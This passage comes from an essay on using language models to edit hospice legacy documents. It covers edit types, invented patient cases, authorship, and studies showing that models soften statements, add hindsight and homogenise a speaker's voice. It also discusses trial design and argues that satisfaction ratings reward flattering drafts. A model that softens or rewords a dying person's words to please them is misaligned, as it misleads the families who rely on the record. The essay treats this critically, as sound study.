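Still, a hospice could use the same design. If the model returns only the timestamps of the passages it would keep, ordinary software can copy those words from the corrected transcript, so the model can't reword them. Omissions could still mislead readers, so the facilitator should also have a list of every passage the model dropped. Reading 6,000 words takes about 25 minutes, much less time than editing from scratch.

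### Edits from smallest to largest

The more an edit changes what the reader learns about the speaker, the less a model should do without asking. The table ranks six kinds of edit roughly by how much they change this.

| Edit | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a filler | "I was, er, I was at the depot" becomes "I was at the depot" | The model can do this alone if it marks the change |
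| Reorder | Arthur's first job moves ahead of his wedding | The model can suggest it and the facilitator checks, but the patient decides if the emphasis changes |
| Paraphrase | "She kept it all going" becomes "She ran the household" | The patient, and only if the original is unclear |
| Soften | "I drank" becomes "I had my struggles" | The model should refuse, but the patient can choose milder words |
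| Omit | The drinking disappears | The model can suggest cutting repetition, but the patient decides on anything about people, feelings or blame |
| Add | "Those were happy days" appears | The model should refuse, but the patient can add whatever he likes |

Softening is probably the hardest of these to catch. If the model adds "those were happy days", a facilitator checking the draft against the recording will find nothing to support it. But if the model changes "I drank" to "I had my struggles", the new wording could pass as a fair summary. A model told to be gentle will usually soften what the person said, so its instructions should explicitly forbid this.

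If Arthur himself wants something gentler, he should supply the words, so that nobody else has to guess how he would put it. Nakazato's *Introduction to Dignity Therapy*, a set of training slides, suggests bringing the recorder to the review meeting in case the therapist wants to capture the patient's changes word for word. Arthur might replace "I drank" with the milder "I was in the pub more than I was home."

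The guidebook also recommends keeping three versions: the original transcript, a copy showing every addition and deletion, and the final text. Any word processor can do this. Arthur doesn't want Susan to see what he took out, so the hospice should delete the transcript and the marked-up copy when it wipes the recording.

### Arthur's passage, edited three ways

Arthur's words about his family were:

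> "I wasn't much of a father. I drank till Susan was twelve, thirteen. Her mother kept it all going. I did teach her to drive, mind, in the depot yard, in the old Bedford."

A light edit tidies the speech:

> "I wasn't much of a father. I drank till Susan was twelve or thirteen. Her mother kept it all going. I did teach Susan to drive, in the depot yard, in the old Bedford."

Changing the second "her" to "Susan" is useful, because a stranger could think Arthur had taught Susan's mother. But the editor also cut "mind". Although the word looks like filler, Arthur uses it to answer his charge against himself, and without it the last sentence is closer to a plain fact. A model with a list of fillers to remove could easily make the same cut.

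A medium edit also puts events in order and rewords them:

> "I drank until Susan was about twelve, and her mother ran the household. Later I taught Susan to drive a Bedford van at the depot. I wasn't much of a father."

Each change follows one of the usual editing rules, but the passage is now harsher than what he said. His judgement of himself comes last and seems to cover the driving lessons too, which he had offered as an exception. "Ran the household" describes a routine, while "kept it all going" suggests that everything might have stopped without her. The editor also guessed that the lessons came after the drinking and that the Bedford was a van, neither of which Arthur said.

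A heavy edit softens the passage:

> "I had my struggles when Susan was small, but her mother was a tower of strength. Some of my happiest times were spent teaching Susan to drive."

This version leaves out the drinking, how long it lasted, and what Arthur thinks of himself as a father. It praises Susan's mother in words that would suit any obituary, and no longer explains what she had to be strong about. It also drops the yard and the Bedford, which Susan might picture at once, and adds a happiness that Arthur never mentioned.

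The light edit with "mind" put back is the best of these. It is slightly clumsy, but nothing in it would puzzle Susan.

### The case for protecting readers

If Susan reads something cruel in her father's life story after his funeral, she can't shout at him and he can't apologise. It's the last thing he said to her on the subject, and she may reread it for thirty years.

The speaker may also not have meant the remark to last. People in pain or short of sleep say things they would later take back, and a dying person may not live long enough to do so. The hospice also bears some responsibility for how the document affects the person who reads it, because it asked the questions, typed up the answers and bound the pages. The guidebook gives the therapist a duty of care to both the patient and the recipient.

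### The case for letting speakers be harsh

The WRVO radio report *For The Dying, A Chance To Rewrite Life* (2011) describes an alcoholic patient of Chochinov's who had lived a very troubled life. Chochinov tried to get him to remember some good times. The man replied that he didn't remember many happy Christmases and wasn't doing this to talk about them, or even to ask for forgiveness. He wanted his grandchildren to know who he had been "so they could choose a better way".

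A gentler version of his story, about a man who had his troubles but loved Christmas, would have been useless to him because it would not have warned his grandchildren. Chochinov meant well and knew the patient, but he still began by steering towards the wrong document. A less experienced editor, or a model instructed to be uplifting, could do much worse.

In *Telling it like it was*, Waring (2021) argues that dignity therapy can unintentionally encourage distorted accounts, which conflict with the self-respect it is supposed to support. He wants patients to reckon honestly with their moral complexity, especially if they are seeking forgiveness or presenting their lives as examples. Softening a patient's harsh words about other people can also distort an account. A woman whose husband beat her may have spent decades being tactful about it, and an editor who tones down her account imposes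 the same tact on what she leaves behind.

On balance, the speaker should decide how hard to be on themselves, and should be free to describe what other people did to them. Protecting readers justifies raising a passage with the speaker, but not removing it without telling them. The hospice can still refuse to print something, but it must tell the speaker while they can still write the words down some other way.

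### A cruel remark about a child

Maureen, another invented patient, is making one document for all three of her grown-up children. In the interview she says, "Paul was a mistake. I never took to him, and he knows it."

A model should flag this and leave the words alone. The facilitator then sees Maureen without her family, reads her the two sentences exactly as she said them, and asks, "Is this what you want Paul to have from you?" She may be horrified and cut them. Or she may explain that she was nineteen and ill for a year after he was born, and that none of it was his fault. Paul might value that explanation more than anything else in the document, and he would never have seen it if an editor had deleted the remark without asking her.

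If she insists on the original words, the hospice should decline to print them. This limits her right to be harsh only narrowly. She can still say that Paul borrowed money and never paid it back, because that describes something he did and he can tell his sisters his side, but he has no way to answer being told that he was a mistake. The case for refusing would be even stronger if Paul were still a child.

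Leaving out the remark doesn't justify replacing it with affection. If Paul reads that Maureen loved all three children equally, he will know it's false and may suspect that she was mocking him. "Paul and I never got on" might be both true and bearable, if she is willing to say it. The guidebook allows separate versions for family and friends, but separate versions for each child are risky because siblings compare them.

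### A confession

Suppose Arthur says early in the interview that he never sent a bus out with bad brakes. Half an hour later he says, "There was one. I'd had a drink and I signed it off without looking. Terry got the sack for it."

An editor should keep both statements in the order Susan's father made them, even if the rule about chronology would order them differently. Cutting one would make the story more consistent, but without the confession Susan would read a boast that her father had taken back. She also needs the boast to see that it took him half an hour to confess. Nobody should add that he has regretted it ever since, unless he says so.

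Arthur asked the facilitator to leave in the bad bits about himself, so it's fairly clear what he wants in Susan's copy. But the person he wronged was Terry, who won't get a copy. The facilitator can ask, "Is this for Susan, or is there somebody else who should hear it?" If Terry is alive, a phone call or a short letter would do more for him than a paragraph in Susan's copy. Arthur may not want to make the call, and the facilitator shouldn't press him.

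### Somebody else's secret

Suppose Arthur mentions that before he met Susan's mother, she had a son and gave him up for adoption. Susan has never heard of this half-brother. Arthur's consent record covers this: "If I start on something that's hers to tell, stop me and ask."

The facilitator should therefore ask, and the best answer is probably for Arthur to talk to Susan's mother, since the secret belongs to her. If she agrees, he can include it, or she can tell Susan herself. If she refuses or he can't face asking, the secret should be removed from the document. The drawback is that Susan may one day learn about her brother from a DNA test and realise that her father died without telling her. But her mother can still tell her, and nobody can take the secret back once it is in print.

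Removing a secret from a draft takes more than deleting the sentence that states it. Suppose Susan doesn't know she has a half-brother. She may start to wonder if another page mentions that she was her mother's second child, or that her mother always went quiet in March. A model can help search for such clues, but somebody who knows the secret should read the whole document afterwards. They should also check that the edited text only leaves out the half-brother and doesn't lie about him, for example by calling Susan an only child.

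### A falsehood the patient wants kept

Some falsehoods are better described as generous memories. WRVO reported on Aida Essenburg, whose 50-page document describes a trip to see her sister. Essenburg wrote that her sister was "quite well" and that they had "a wonderful visit". Her daughter, Kate Frego, who was also there, remembered that her aunt was very sick and disoriented, that relatives were taking advantage of her, and that the visitors had to sort out her bank accounts and get her to eat again.

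Frego believed that her mother, so close to death, had chosen to remember the happy parts and wasn't lying. Frego began carrying the document in her bag. An editor who had known the facts and corrected them would have made the account more accurate but less like her mother. Leaving the passage alone was right, although a daughter who had been hurt on that trip might have felt differently.

The case is harder if the patient admits that a change they want is untrue. Suppose Arthur hears the draft and says, "Put that I stopped when she was five. I know it was later, but put five." A model would take this as an instruction to change a number and would probably follow it. The new sentence would even match something he had said on tape.

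The facilitator should refuse and explain why. Susan remembers the seven or eight years the change would erase, and she might conclude that her father had forgotten them or hoped that she had. The facilitator can offer to leave the age out, since "I drank when Susan was young" is less specific but still true. If he only wants to add a few pounds to a fish he once caught, the facilitator can make the change, because it won't hurt anyone and nobody will rely on it.

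Arthur may be asking for the change because he can't bear the true number. Waring accepts that some people's self-respect is damaged beyond adequate repair, and that affirming their self-esteem can then give them much-needed solace. But the affirmation has to be appropriate, and a false date is unlikely to be appropriate if Susan will recognise it. Arthur has already said something in his own favour that he believes is true, in the sentence about the Bedford. The facilitator can read it to him again and ask whether he would like to say more about those afternoons.

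## Authorship: whose voice it is, and what approval proves

After editing, Arthur's story is four pages long, in the first person, with his name at the top. Susan will read it as her father talking. But a model picked many of the passages and may have worded a few of them, so it is fair to ask in what sense the pages are his.

People often put their names to sentences someone else wrote. Politicians have speechwriters, and celebrities hire ghostwriters for their memoirs. Such a text might still count as theirs because they supplied the content, controlled the choices, or recognise the result and stand by it.

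### What makes Arthur the author

If content makes Arthur the author, as most people would first assume, it has to include how he judged what he did and how strongly he put it, as well as the facts. He lived the life and told the facilitator about it, so any rain or guilt that a model adds to the driving lessons isn't his. But the subject of a biography may supply nearly all the facts, and we still don't call that person its author. Likewise, "I had my struggles when Susan was small" draws on what Arthur said, but that isn't enough to make him its author.

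Content isn't always necessary either. A minister who reads out an adviser's speech has made the promises in it, even if none of the ideas were hers. Control explains this better, because she decided to give the speech, as a celebrity decides what goes into a memoir. Arthur made similar decisions when he chose Susan as his reader and told the facilitator to leave in the bad bits about himself.

Control is an imperfect test of authorship because people can only choose from what they are shown. If a model offers Arthur three versions of a paragraph and all of them leave out the drinking, he can choose freely and the drinking will still be missing from his story. Control also takes energy, and it would be odd if he became less of an author each day because he was too tired to make as many decisions.

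Recognition is easier for Arthur. If he hears a sentence and says, "That's it, that's what I meant," it can reasonably be called his even though somebody else found the words. He can sign a birthday card with a printed verse and mean every line. But Susan knows the verse came from a shop, and she will take the wording of his life story as a clue to how he thought. Accepting a sentence makes Arthur responsible for it, but doesn't mean he said it in the interview. His acceptance counts only if he understood what he was accepting.

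Medical journals have also had to deal with ghostwriting. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) summarises a widely used rule for who counts as an author of a medical paper. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for it. Arthur can do all of this without typing a word, as long as he critically revises the draft. A model that writes the draft doesn't qualify as an author under this rule, because it can't answer to Susan for what the draft says.

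A hospice can apply different standards to different sentences without settling the philosophical question of authorship. Arthur only has to recognize a linking sentence such as "After that I went to the depot." Anything about people, feelings or blame should be something he said himself, in the interview or while correcting the draft.

### Who people feel wrote the text

Draxler and colleagues ran two experiments on how people regard text that a model wrote for them. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one themselves and used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the other three. For one of these they changed up to 30 words of the model's draft, for another they chose one of three texts, and for the third they took a single text as it was.

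People tended to say the model's postcards should belong to the AI and not to them. Yet for each kind of postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI when they filled in an empty box for the author's name. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

People felt more in control when they edited a text, but no more in control when they chose from three texts than when they received one. Those who felt more in control also felt more ownership, though even the edited postcards did not clearly feel more their own than the other two kinds. Offering Arthur three finished drafts to choose from would therefore be a poor way to make the story his.

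Half of the participants had a model trained on samples of their own writing, and the other half only believed they did. The experiment found no difference between the groups in how much the postcards felt like theirs, but with 15 people in each group it could easily have missed one. Still, a hospice should be careful about telling patients that its software "has learned your voice", because the claim alone may make them more willing to accept the draft.

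In the second experiment, 96 people received two ready-made postcards. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time people picked the authors from a menu, and 74% credited the AI while 82% credited the human. They also felt more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it. Several described the AI as a tool, like a word processor. A patient who sees it that way may not think that a program has put words in his mouth. But the postcards were about trips nobody had taken, so we can infer little from the percentages about how people would credit help with a life story.

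Matching a person's style can make the feeling of ownership misleading, because the person may feel more like the author while writing less of the text. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone and a proposal and a cover letter with a model suggesting sentences, in varying order. Felt ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the two assisted texts, although some of that may be due to the different tasks. When the suggestions imitated a sample of the person's earlier writing, felt ownership recovered by about 0.43 points, but people also used more of the model's text, by about five percentage points.

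### How a model changes a voice

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) asked three leading models of March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to improve 300 personal stories. All three changed the stories in the same direction. On average, contractions such as "wasn't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. The transcripts of oral histories, which are the closest to Arthur's interview, had the largest drop in contractions.

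The models also added hindsight. Phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common, and words that give reasons, such as "because", became rarer. The added hindsight matters more than the commas because a sentence such as "Looking back, I drank too much" would make Arthur appear to have reached a settled view of his drinking, when he said only that he drank and for how long.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the changes by about a third, but hindsight still increased. Two of the models overcorrected and added a few contractions, which could make Arthur sound folksier than he is. Asking the models only to rewrite the story, without mentioning improvement, changed the stories about as much as the first request did. None of the three requests forbade rewording, and a strict ban might work better.

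Narrower instructions don't guarantee that the meaning will survive either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three smaller models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, the meaning shifted even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". The model dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may explain some of the changes. But "perhaps" is as easy to lose as Arthur's "mind", and it affects the meaning in a similar way.

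The pull is stronger for people whose English is further from a model's usual style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. For some of them, GPT-4o suggested how to finish their sentences. With the suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, out of a maximum of 1, mostly because the writing moved towards American style.

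A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5% with them. For an email asking the boss for leave, which had no food or festivals to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The details also changed. One Indian participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali. Another, with AI suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the goddess, and called the festival a time of "joyous celebrations" that was "filled with happiness and warmth". These were different people, so the second might have left the goddess out anyway, but a family would learn more from the first account.

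*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports a similar effect in research abstracts, where rewriting by a model weakened traces of the writers' first languages. The researchers call their result an upper bound because people rarely run an entire text through a model, but a hospice would be doing so if it sent a whole transcript to a model for rewriting.

People who edit a model's draft can put some of their own voice back, but they may not notice what is still missing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 adults write texts such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies, some alone and some by editing a model's draft. One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". The researchers compared the texts using software that measures writing habits. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style,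 but the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to what the same person had written alone. They were also more like other people's edited texts than like that person's own unaided writing.

The participants rated the edited texts just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. They may have missed the model's habits, or the software may have measured habits that nobody cares about. The software also had only a few unaided texts to compare with, and those were on different subjects. The study did not ask readers who knew the writers to judge the texts. Susan has heard her father talk for decades and could well notice something that he doesn't.

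### What the read-back is for

Human editors can flatten a voice too, and dignity therapy relies on reading the document back to the patient to catch this. Schuelke and Rubenstein explain that the session lets the patient make corrections and hear the document as other people will read it. Reading aloud also exposes sentences that nobody would say, and it suits people too weak to hold a page or concentrate on print.

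Alex Unger, a 19-year-old with end-stage heart disease, heard his document over a video call and said it sounded "just like I was talking". Miracle Akbar, who was 16 and had cancer, could only whisper her interview. Her story contained so much hardship that Schuelke and Rubenstein worried about reading it back to her. She told them, "It's perfect," and later read it aloud to the guests at a party she had wanted to hold before she died. Her reading is much better evidence that the story was in her voice than her initial approval, because she chose to repeat every sentence in front of people who knew her.

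The US health service for veterans uses a similar review on a large scale. VA Boston's *My Life, My Story* describes a programme in which someone interviews a veteran, writes up the story in the first person and goes through it with them. The story goes into the medical record only with the veteran's permission. At the Boston hospitals, more than 800 students and trainees in fields such as medicine, pharmacy and social work have taken part. Nationally, the programme has collected over 5,000 stories at 60 medical centres.

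A veteran can therefore agree that a story is right and still keep it out of the record. Hospices should also separate these two decisions. Arthur might accept that a passage about his marriage is accurate but not want Susan to have it. In the veterans' programme, a nurse who is puzzled by a sentence can also ask the veteran about it at the next appointment, an advantage that a legacy document lacks.

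### Why approval is weak evidence

Arthur only has to say yes to approve a draft, but to object he has to remember a sentence, interrupt somebody who has been kind to him and think of something better. If he is short of breath, he may let a small mistake go. Developers also train models partly on what people like, so the models' drafts are likely to be easy to approve.

People readily recognise themselves in text that goes beyond what they said. In 2023, researchers asked 26 adults to each record 50 passing thoughts over two days. GPT-4 used these thoughts and basic facts about each person to write a story of who they were. Twenty-five rated their story mostly or completely accurate, and 19 said they had learned something about themselves from it. That may be useful in therapy, but in a legacy document it would be a warning sign, because if Arthur learns something new about himself from the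 text, it probably contains something he didn't say.

The stories may have been accurate, but nobody rated a story about someone else, so we can't tell how closely they fitted each person. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed in the 1940s that students would rate a personality sketch as highly accurate even though he had given them all the same one. The 2023 researchers also had GPT-4 infer from each story 25 thoughts the person might have. Only 14 of the 26 people rated those as mostly or completely accurate. A specific thought seems easier to reject than a general portrait.

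Specific mistakes can still get through. In *Representing Chronic Pain Experiences Through Manual and AI-Driven Vignettes*, Lakha, Pennefather and colleagues (2026) worked with video diaries by one wheelchair user with chronic pain. An experienced researcher and an early free version of ChatGPT each turned the diaries into short written accounts. The participant found the researcher's versions more validating and called ChatGPT's approach "more dehumanized", though useful for staff who need the facts quickly.

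But the researcher's account of a school visit in Hanoi was wrong. The participant said about ten people had to lift the wheelchair up four steps, and ChatGPT reported this correctly. The researcher wrote that several people "required a wheelchair" to reach the main floor, and added that the participant stayed there to avoid inconveniencing others. That motive isn't in the transcript, though it may have come from the participant's other notes.

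Two senior researchers and the participant had reviewed the accounts, and the participant's published comments mention neither problem. One person's reaction to an old model can't establish which method is better, but it shows that someone can prefer an account of their own life, for good reasons, without correcting a plain mistake in it.

### A stronger read-back

Four pages take about a quarter of an hour to read aloud. The read-back took about half an hour in the 2011 trial and about an hour for Schuelke and Rubenstein, so there is time to do more than read. A better session would use the extra time to find out what Arthur thinks, rather than rely on him to interrupt. The method below is a proposal and needs to be tried with patients.

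The facilitator comes on Monday morning, when Arthur is usually at his clearest, and begins by asking about a fact that is already in doubt. It is better to ask "What year did you start at the depot?" than "You started in 1969, is that right?", and to ask before he hears the date in the draft. If he gives a different year, they can sort it out. If he can't follow the question at all, the facilitator shouldn't ask him to approve anything that day.

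Planting a mistake to see whether he notices would be a tougher test of whether he is paying attention, but it would mean deceiving him. He might come to believe the false detail, or die before anyone removed it. There will be enough real doubts to ask him about instead.

The facilitator then reads a few sentences at a time, starting with the passages about Susan and her mother in case he tires. After each passage, the facilitator asks, "What would you change?" This wording implies that there is something to change, which makes it easier to complain. If he says "Nothing", the facilitator can ask what he would want Susan to take from the passage. If he answers, "That her mum did it all," and the draft is mostly about him, the facilitator has found a problem that asking "Is that all right?" would not have revealed.

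For two or three important sentences, Arthur should hear two wordings, one from the recording and one from the draft, without being told which is his. He might hear "Her mother kept it all going" and "Her mother ran the household", and he can choose either or neither. If he keeps choosing his own words, the editing has gone too far and the facilitator should go back to the transcript. If he prefers the model's wording, he can have it. The facilitator should vary the order between pairs, since a tired listener may pick the last thing he heard.

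Since Arthur can't hear what is missing, the facilitator should also bring a short list of the larger cuts and say, for instance, "We left out the strike and your brother's wedding. Do you want either of them in?"

The second sitting is on Tuesday. The facilitator first asks whether anything has been bothering him, because people often think of the right word after the visitor has gone. Then he hears the corrected story from beginning to end without questions, because constant checking would spoil one of the pleasures of the therapy. Afterwards the facilitator asks him whether the story is right and, as a separate question, whether Susan may have it.

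If he is too ill for a second sitting, his approval from Monday still applies to what he heard. The facilitator should record which passages he heard, so that nobody later claims he approved the rest.

### The note on the last page, and the recording

Arthur asked for a line at the end so that Susan would know about the program. "Written with the help of AI" would be true but nearly useless. She might think that a machine had made up the story from a few facts, or that it had only corrected the spelling. The note should say what the program did, who checked it and what her father heard. The facilitator should write it under their own name, because Arthur can't vouch for checks he didn't see:

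> "Arthur told me this story aloud. A computer program typed up the recording and suggested what to cut. I checked every sentence against the recording. Arthur heard the whole story on two different days and changed seven things. The words are his, apart from the sentence about the depot closing, which the program suggested and he decided to keep. Nobody has checked his dates or memories against other records."

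The exact number of changes isn't important, but Susan can tell from it that he did more than simply approve the text. The note identifies the borrowed sentence because a mark on the page would distract her every time she read it. If there were twenty such sentences, the right response would be to restore his words rather than lengthen the note. The hospice can keep the model's name and version in its own files, since it will have more use for them than Susan would.

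Staff should write the note by choosing from fixed options on a form, such as "typed up", "cut", "reordered" and "reworded". In the postcard experiments by Draxler and colleagues, about three quarters of people credited the AI when a menu listed it as an option, compared with under a quarter when they had a blank box to fill in. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the menu may not explain the whole gap, but a form is free and doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

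Neither a note nor a rewritten text can show Susan how her father sounded. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original among the 300, using only spelling patterns and word length. This method found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and less than 2% of the other two models'. A human reader could match most of them by their content, but the style was largely gone. If a model rewrites a story and nobody keeps the recording or an accurate transcript, it may be impossible to tell later how the person talked.

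It makes sense to offer most patients the option of leaving the recording with the text. Arthur wanted his wiped once the story was printed because he didn't want Susan to hear what he had taken out. That is a reason to destroy the parts he cut, but he may feel differently about the rest. The facilitator can offer to save a few minutes of audio containing only passages that are in the document, and let him listen before he decides. He may still say no, perhaps because he doesn't want Susan to remember him short of breath. The facilitator should then wipe everything as agreed, and Susan will still have the passage about the depot yard almost word for word, including the word "mind".

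## Testing whether a model's help does good

Arthur's facilitator can check one story against one recording, but finding out whether a model's help generally benefits patients and families requires trials. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing legacy documents made with a language model to those made without one.

### Trials under way

The closest study is a pilot at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group (NCT07009210). Mayo Clinic plans to enrol 40 adults whose illness carries a high risk of death in a programme called Reflections: My Story. A trained facilitator talks with each patient, and the two edit the transcript into a legacy document. The registration doesn't specify which steps the AI performs, so a hospice could learn little from good results unless the final report does.

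Everyone in the pilot gets the programme. The pilot tests whether the programme is feasible, measured by how many people enrol and finish, and whether patients find it acceptable. The details come from Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations. Five to ten days after receiving the document, patients fill in a seven-item questionnaire called "Was It Worth It", answering most items with yes, no or uncertain. The first patient enrolled in August 2025. The team expected to finish collecting its main data by 1 December 2026 and to complete the study in June 2027. In April 2026, Mayo Clinic listed no publications from the study.

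Power's *AI Assisted Personalized Legacy Program for Serious Illness*, a recruitment page for the pilot, already tells patients that research has shown the programme eases distress. No published result supports this claim. The claim could also skew the pilot's results, because patients who expect relief may rate the programme more highly.

A 2025 report by Okere, Johnson and colleagues is about adapting an AI-assisted legacy programme for minority patients. Velasco Yanez and colleagues list it as a pilot study but give only its aim. Power quotes a line about using the tool with patients of various racial and ethnic backgrounds "to assess biases", but the line gives no results. Such biases are worth assessing because a model that pulls everyone's English towards one style will do most damage to people who talk least like it. A trial can measure that damage only if it enrols enough of those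 people. Of the 579 patients in the large American trial by Wilkie and colleagues, 448 were White, 103 were Black and five were Asian.

Two newer Mayo Clinic studies involve recordings, though neither registration describes any use of a language model. *Voices* records patients for about an hour, with a caregiver if they wish, and measures the change in their Dignity Impact Scale scores. In *Audiovisual Dignity Therapy (DT) Via Videoconferencing*, trained collaborators turn the interview into a legacy film.

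A trial in Taiwan did use a language model with seriously ill people. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University's *The Effectiveness of the Psychological Care of AI Emotional Companion Assistants* enrolled 50 patients with advanced cancer and compared depression, anxiety and demoralisation between those who used an AI companion app and a control group. It finished in December 2025, but its registry entry gives no results. The app doesn't produce a legacy document, and the trial excluded people over 65, so Arthur would have been too old to enrol.

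### The limits of a single group

A small pilot can show that an approach isn't feasible before researchers waste effort on a trial of several hundred people. For example, dignity therapy by telehealth "Is Not Feasible in the Deep South", according to the title of a 2024 University of Alabama thesis listed by Velasco Yanez and colleagues.

With only 40 patients, even simple rates are quite uncertain. If 30 of them finish, the true completion rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%. If none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 7%, because a programme that seriously harmed 7% of patients would harm none in a group of 40 about one time in twenty.

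The missing comparison group is a bigger problem. Even if nearly everyone in the Mayo pilot says it was worth it, patients say the same about dignity therapy without AI. The pilot participants' answers could reflect the facilitator's company, the pleasure of telling the story or the document itself. The AI might have improved the programme, or made it slightly worse without anyone noticing. Neither of the pilot's main measures compares the document with the recording, and the questionnaire won't reach anyone who dies within a few days of receiving the document.

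### Outcomes worth measuring

Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found researchers mostly judge model-based reminiscence systems in single sessions, by how fluent the conversation was or how much story it produced. A program could do well on these measures if Arthur talked fluently to it for an hour, even if it then turned his drinking into "struggles". The table lists a fuller set of proposed measures.

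| Outcome | Instrument | When | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: dignity impact | Dignity Impact Scale, 7 to 35 points | Before the interview, and 5 to 10 days after the document | Praise from the software may raise it |
| Patient: generativity | The generativity questions from the 2017 trial of life review with and without a document | Same | Patients may feel they have left something valuable even if it is inaccurate |
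| Patient: distress | Patient Dignity Inventory, and Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale | Same | Floor effect, and the illness gets worse in the meantime |
| Patient: regret | Decision Regret Scale (five statements), plus "Is there anything you wish you had said, or hadn't?" | The day after the interview, and after the read-back | Nobody regrets a cut they don't know about |
| Document: unsupported statements per 1,000 words | Two people check the text against the recording | First draft and final text | A short, bland document scores well |
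| Document: important omissions | The patient names what must stay in, and a checker looks for it | List made the day after the interview | A tired patient names too little |
| Document: the speaker's voice | Somebody who knows the patient chooses between two unlabelled versions of a passage | After the patient approves both for this use | People may choose the nicer version |
| Recipients: comfort and hurt | Separate questions for each, and a short interview | 3, 6 and 12 months after the death | The people most hurt may not reply |
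| Recipients: distortion | "Is there anything here that isn't like him?" | Same | The relative's memory may be wrong too |
| Harms: withdrawals, and deaths before completion | A count of everyone who agreed to take part, with reasons | Throughout | Skipping the read-back improves the count |
| Burden: staff hours | A time log for each task | Throughout | Leaving out the checking makes software look cheap |

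The Dignity Impact Scale is more useful for comparing a whole programme with no programme than for comparing two ways of editing the document. One of its statements, Koch and colleagues report, is that the past month's care has given the patient a stronger sense of purpose. That care includes pain relief and night nursing. If two groups have the same facilitator and differ only in who edited the four-page document, their scores may hardly differ even when one set of documents is much worse.

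A change in regret is also hard to interpret. *Final Happiness* (2025), a study based on interviews with 14 lonely dying people, describes one who kept talking about failing a college entrance exam. Over several tellings, the person came to accept the failure and to see the effort itself as a form of happiness. If a model had asked the questions, questionnaires before and after would have recorded the same improvement whether the person reached that view alone or the model suggested it. Evaluators would need to read the transcript to see who expressed the view first.

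The patient is a better judge of omissions than an expert editor. In the Johns Hopkins study, the editor decided what counted by taste. If Arthur says the day after the interview that his story must include the drinking, Susan's mother and the depot yard, a checker can look for them.

Trials of dignity therapy usually mean something else by fidelity. Wilkie and colleagues scored 219 transcripts on whether the nurse or chaplain followed the manual, and 93% got at least 12 points out of 15. A model could follow the manual perfectly and still invent details, such as rain during the driving lesson.

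The test of voice works only if both versions contain the same facts, because otherwise a friend will choose the one with the familiar story. The reader also shouldn't be Susan. Her father chose what to leave her, and she shouldn't have to read a rejected draft for the sake of research.

Studies need to follow recipients for longer than most trials allow. A comment in ecancer's *New psychotherapy intervention improves end of life experience for dying patients* raises the problem of measuring what a document does for a three-year-old whose mother dies of cancer. Twelve months would be far too short for that child. Even three months is difficult, since Seiler and colleagues had lost more than half of the caregivers in their study to follow-up by then. If some recipients have not opened the document when researchers call, the researchers should record that and not urge them to open it.

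To measure burden, Hall and colleagues planned to log the time their therapist spent interviewing, transcribing and editing, including work on therapies that patients never finished. A trial of a model also has to include the time spent checking its drafts. If a program drafts a story in ten seconds but a facilitator then spends three hours comparing it with the recording, the hospice has saved no editing time.

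### Why satisfaction would reward flattery

Patient satisfaction is easy to measure but is a weak test of whether a model's help does good, because patients are nearly always satisfied. In one early study that Kittelson tabulates, all 15 American patients with advanced colon cancer were satisfied with dignity therapy, although no other measure changed significantly. In another, 93% of 29 Australians with motor neurone disease were satisfied, with no significant change in hope, spirituality or dignity. When the human version scores this high, a better version has little room to score higher, and a worse one may score just as well.

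Ratings could also lead a hospice to choose the worse software. Suppose it tries two editing programs. One keeps Arthur's sentence about Susan's mother keeping it all going. The other changes the sentence to describe her as a tower of strength and cuts the mention of drinking. Arthur is tired and finds the second version easier to hear, so he gives it five out of five. A hospice that chooses by average rating will buy the second program.

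Dying people may be especially inclined to reward flattery. Many of those interviewed for *Final Happiness* watched the interviewer closely after answering, waiting for a response that would validate their existence. They would probably rate a program highly if it always gave such a response.

Models already do well on ratings of this kind. The Gold Foundation's *Jeffrey Silver Humanism in Healthcare Research Roundup* summarises a 2025 review of 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals. In 13 of them, the chatbot's replies scored significantly higher for empathy. But the raters had not taken part in the conversations, and 14 of the studies used unvalidated scales. The review is good evidence that a model can sound kind, but it doesn't show whether anyone was better off for talking to one.

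Satisfaction is still worth recording because a low score is a warning. The person who read the story aloud shouldn't collect the scores. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Effectiveness of Dignity Therapy*, the study of the 29 Australians, patients returned their final questionnaires by post or gave their answers to a second researcher.

The Dignity Impact Scale has some of the same problem. Its statements are about how much good the care has done, so flattery could raise the score. A model should therefore have to pass separate tests of dignity impact and the document's accuracy, and a high score on the first shouldn't make up for failing the second.

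### What to compare with what

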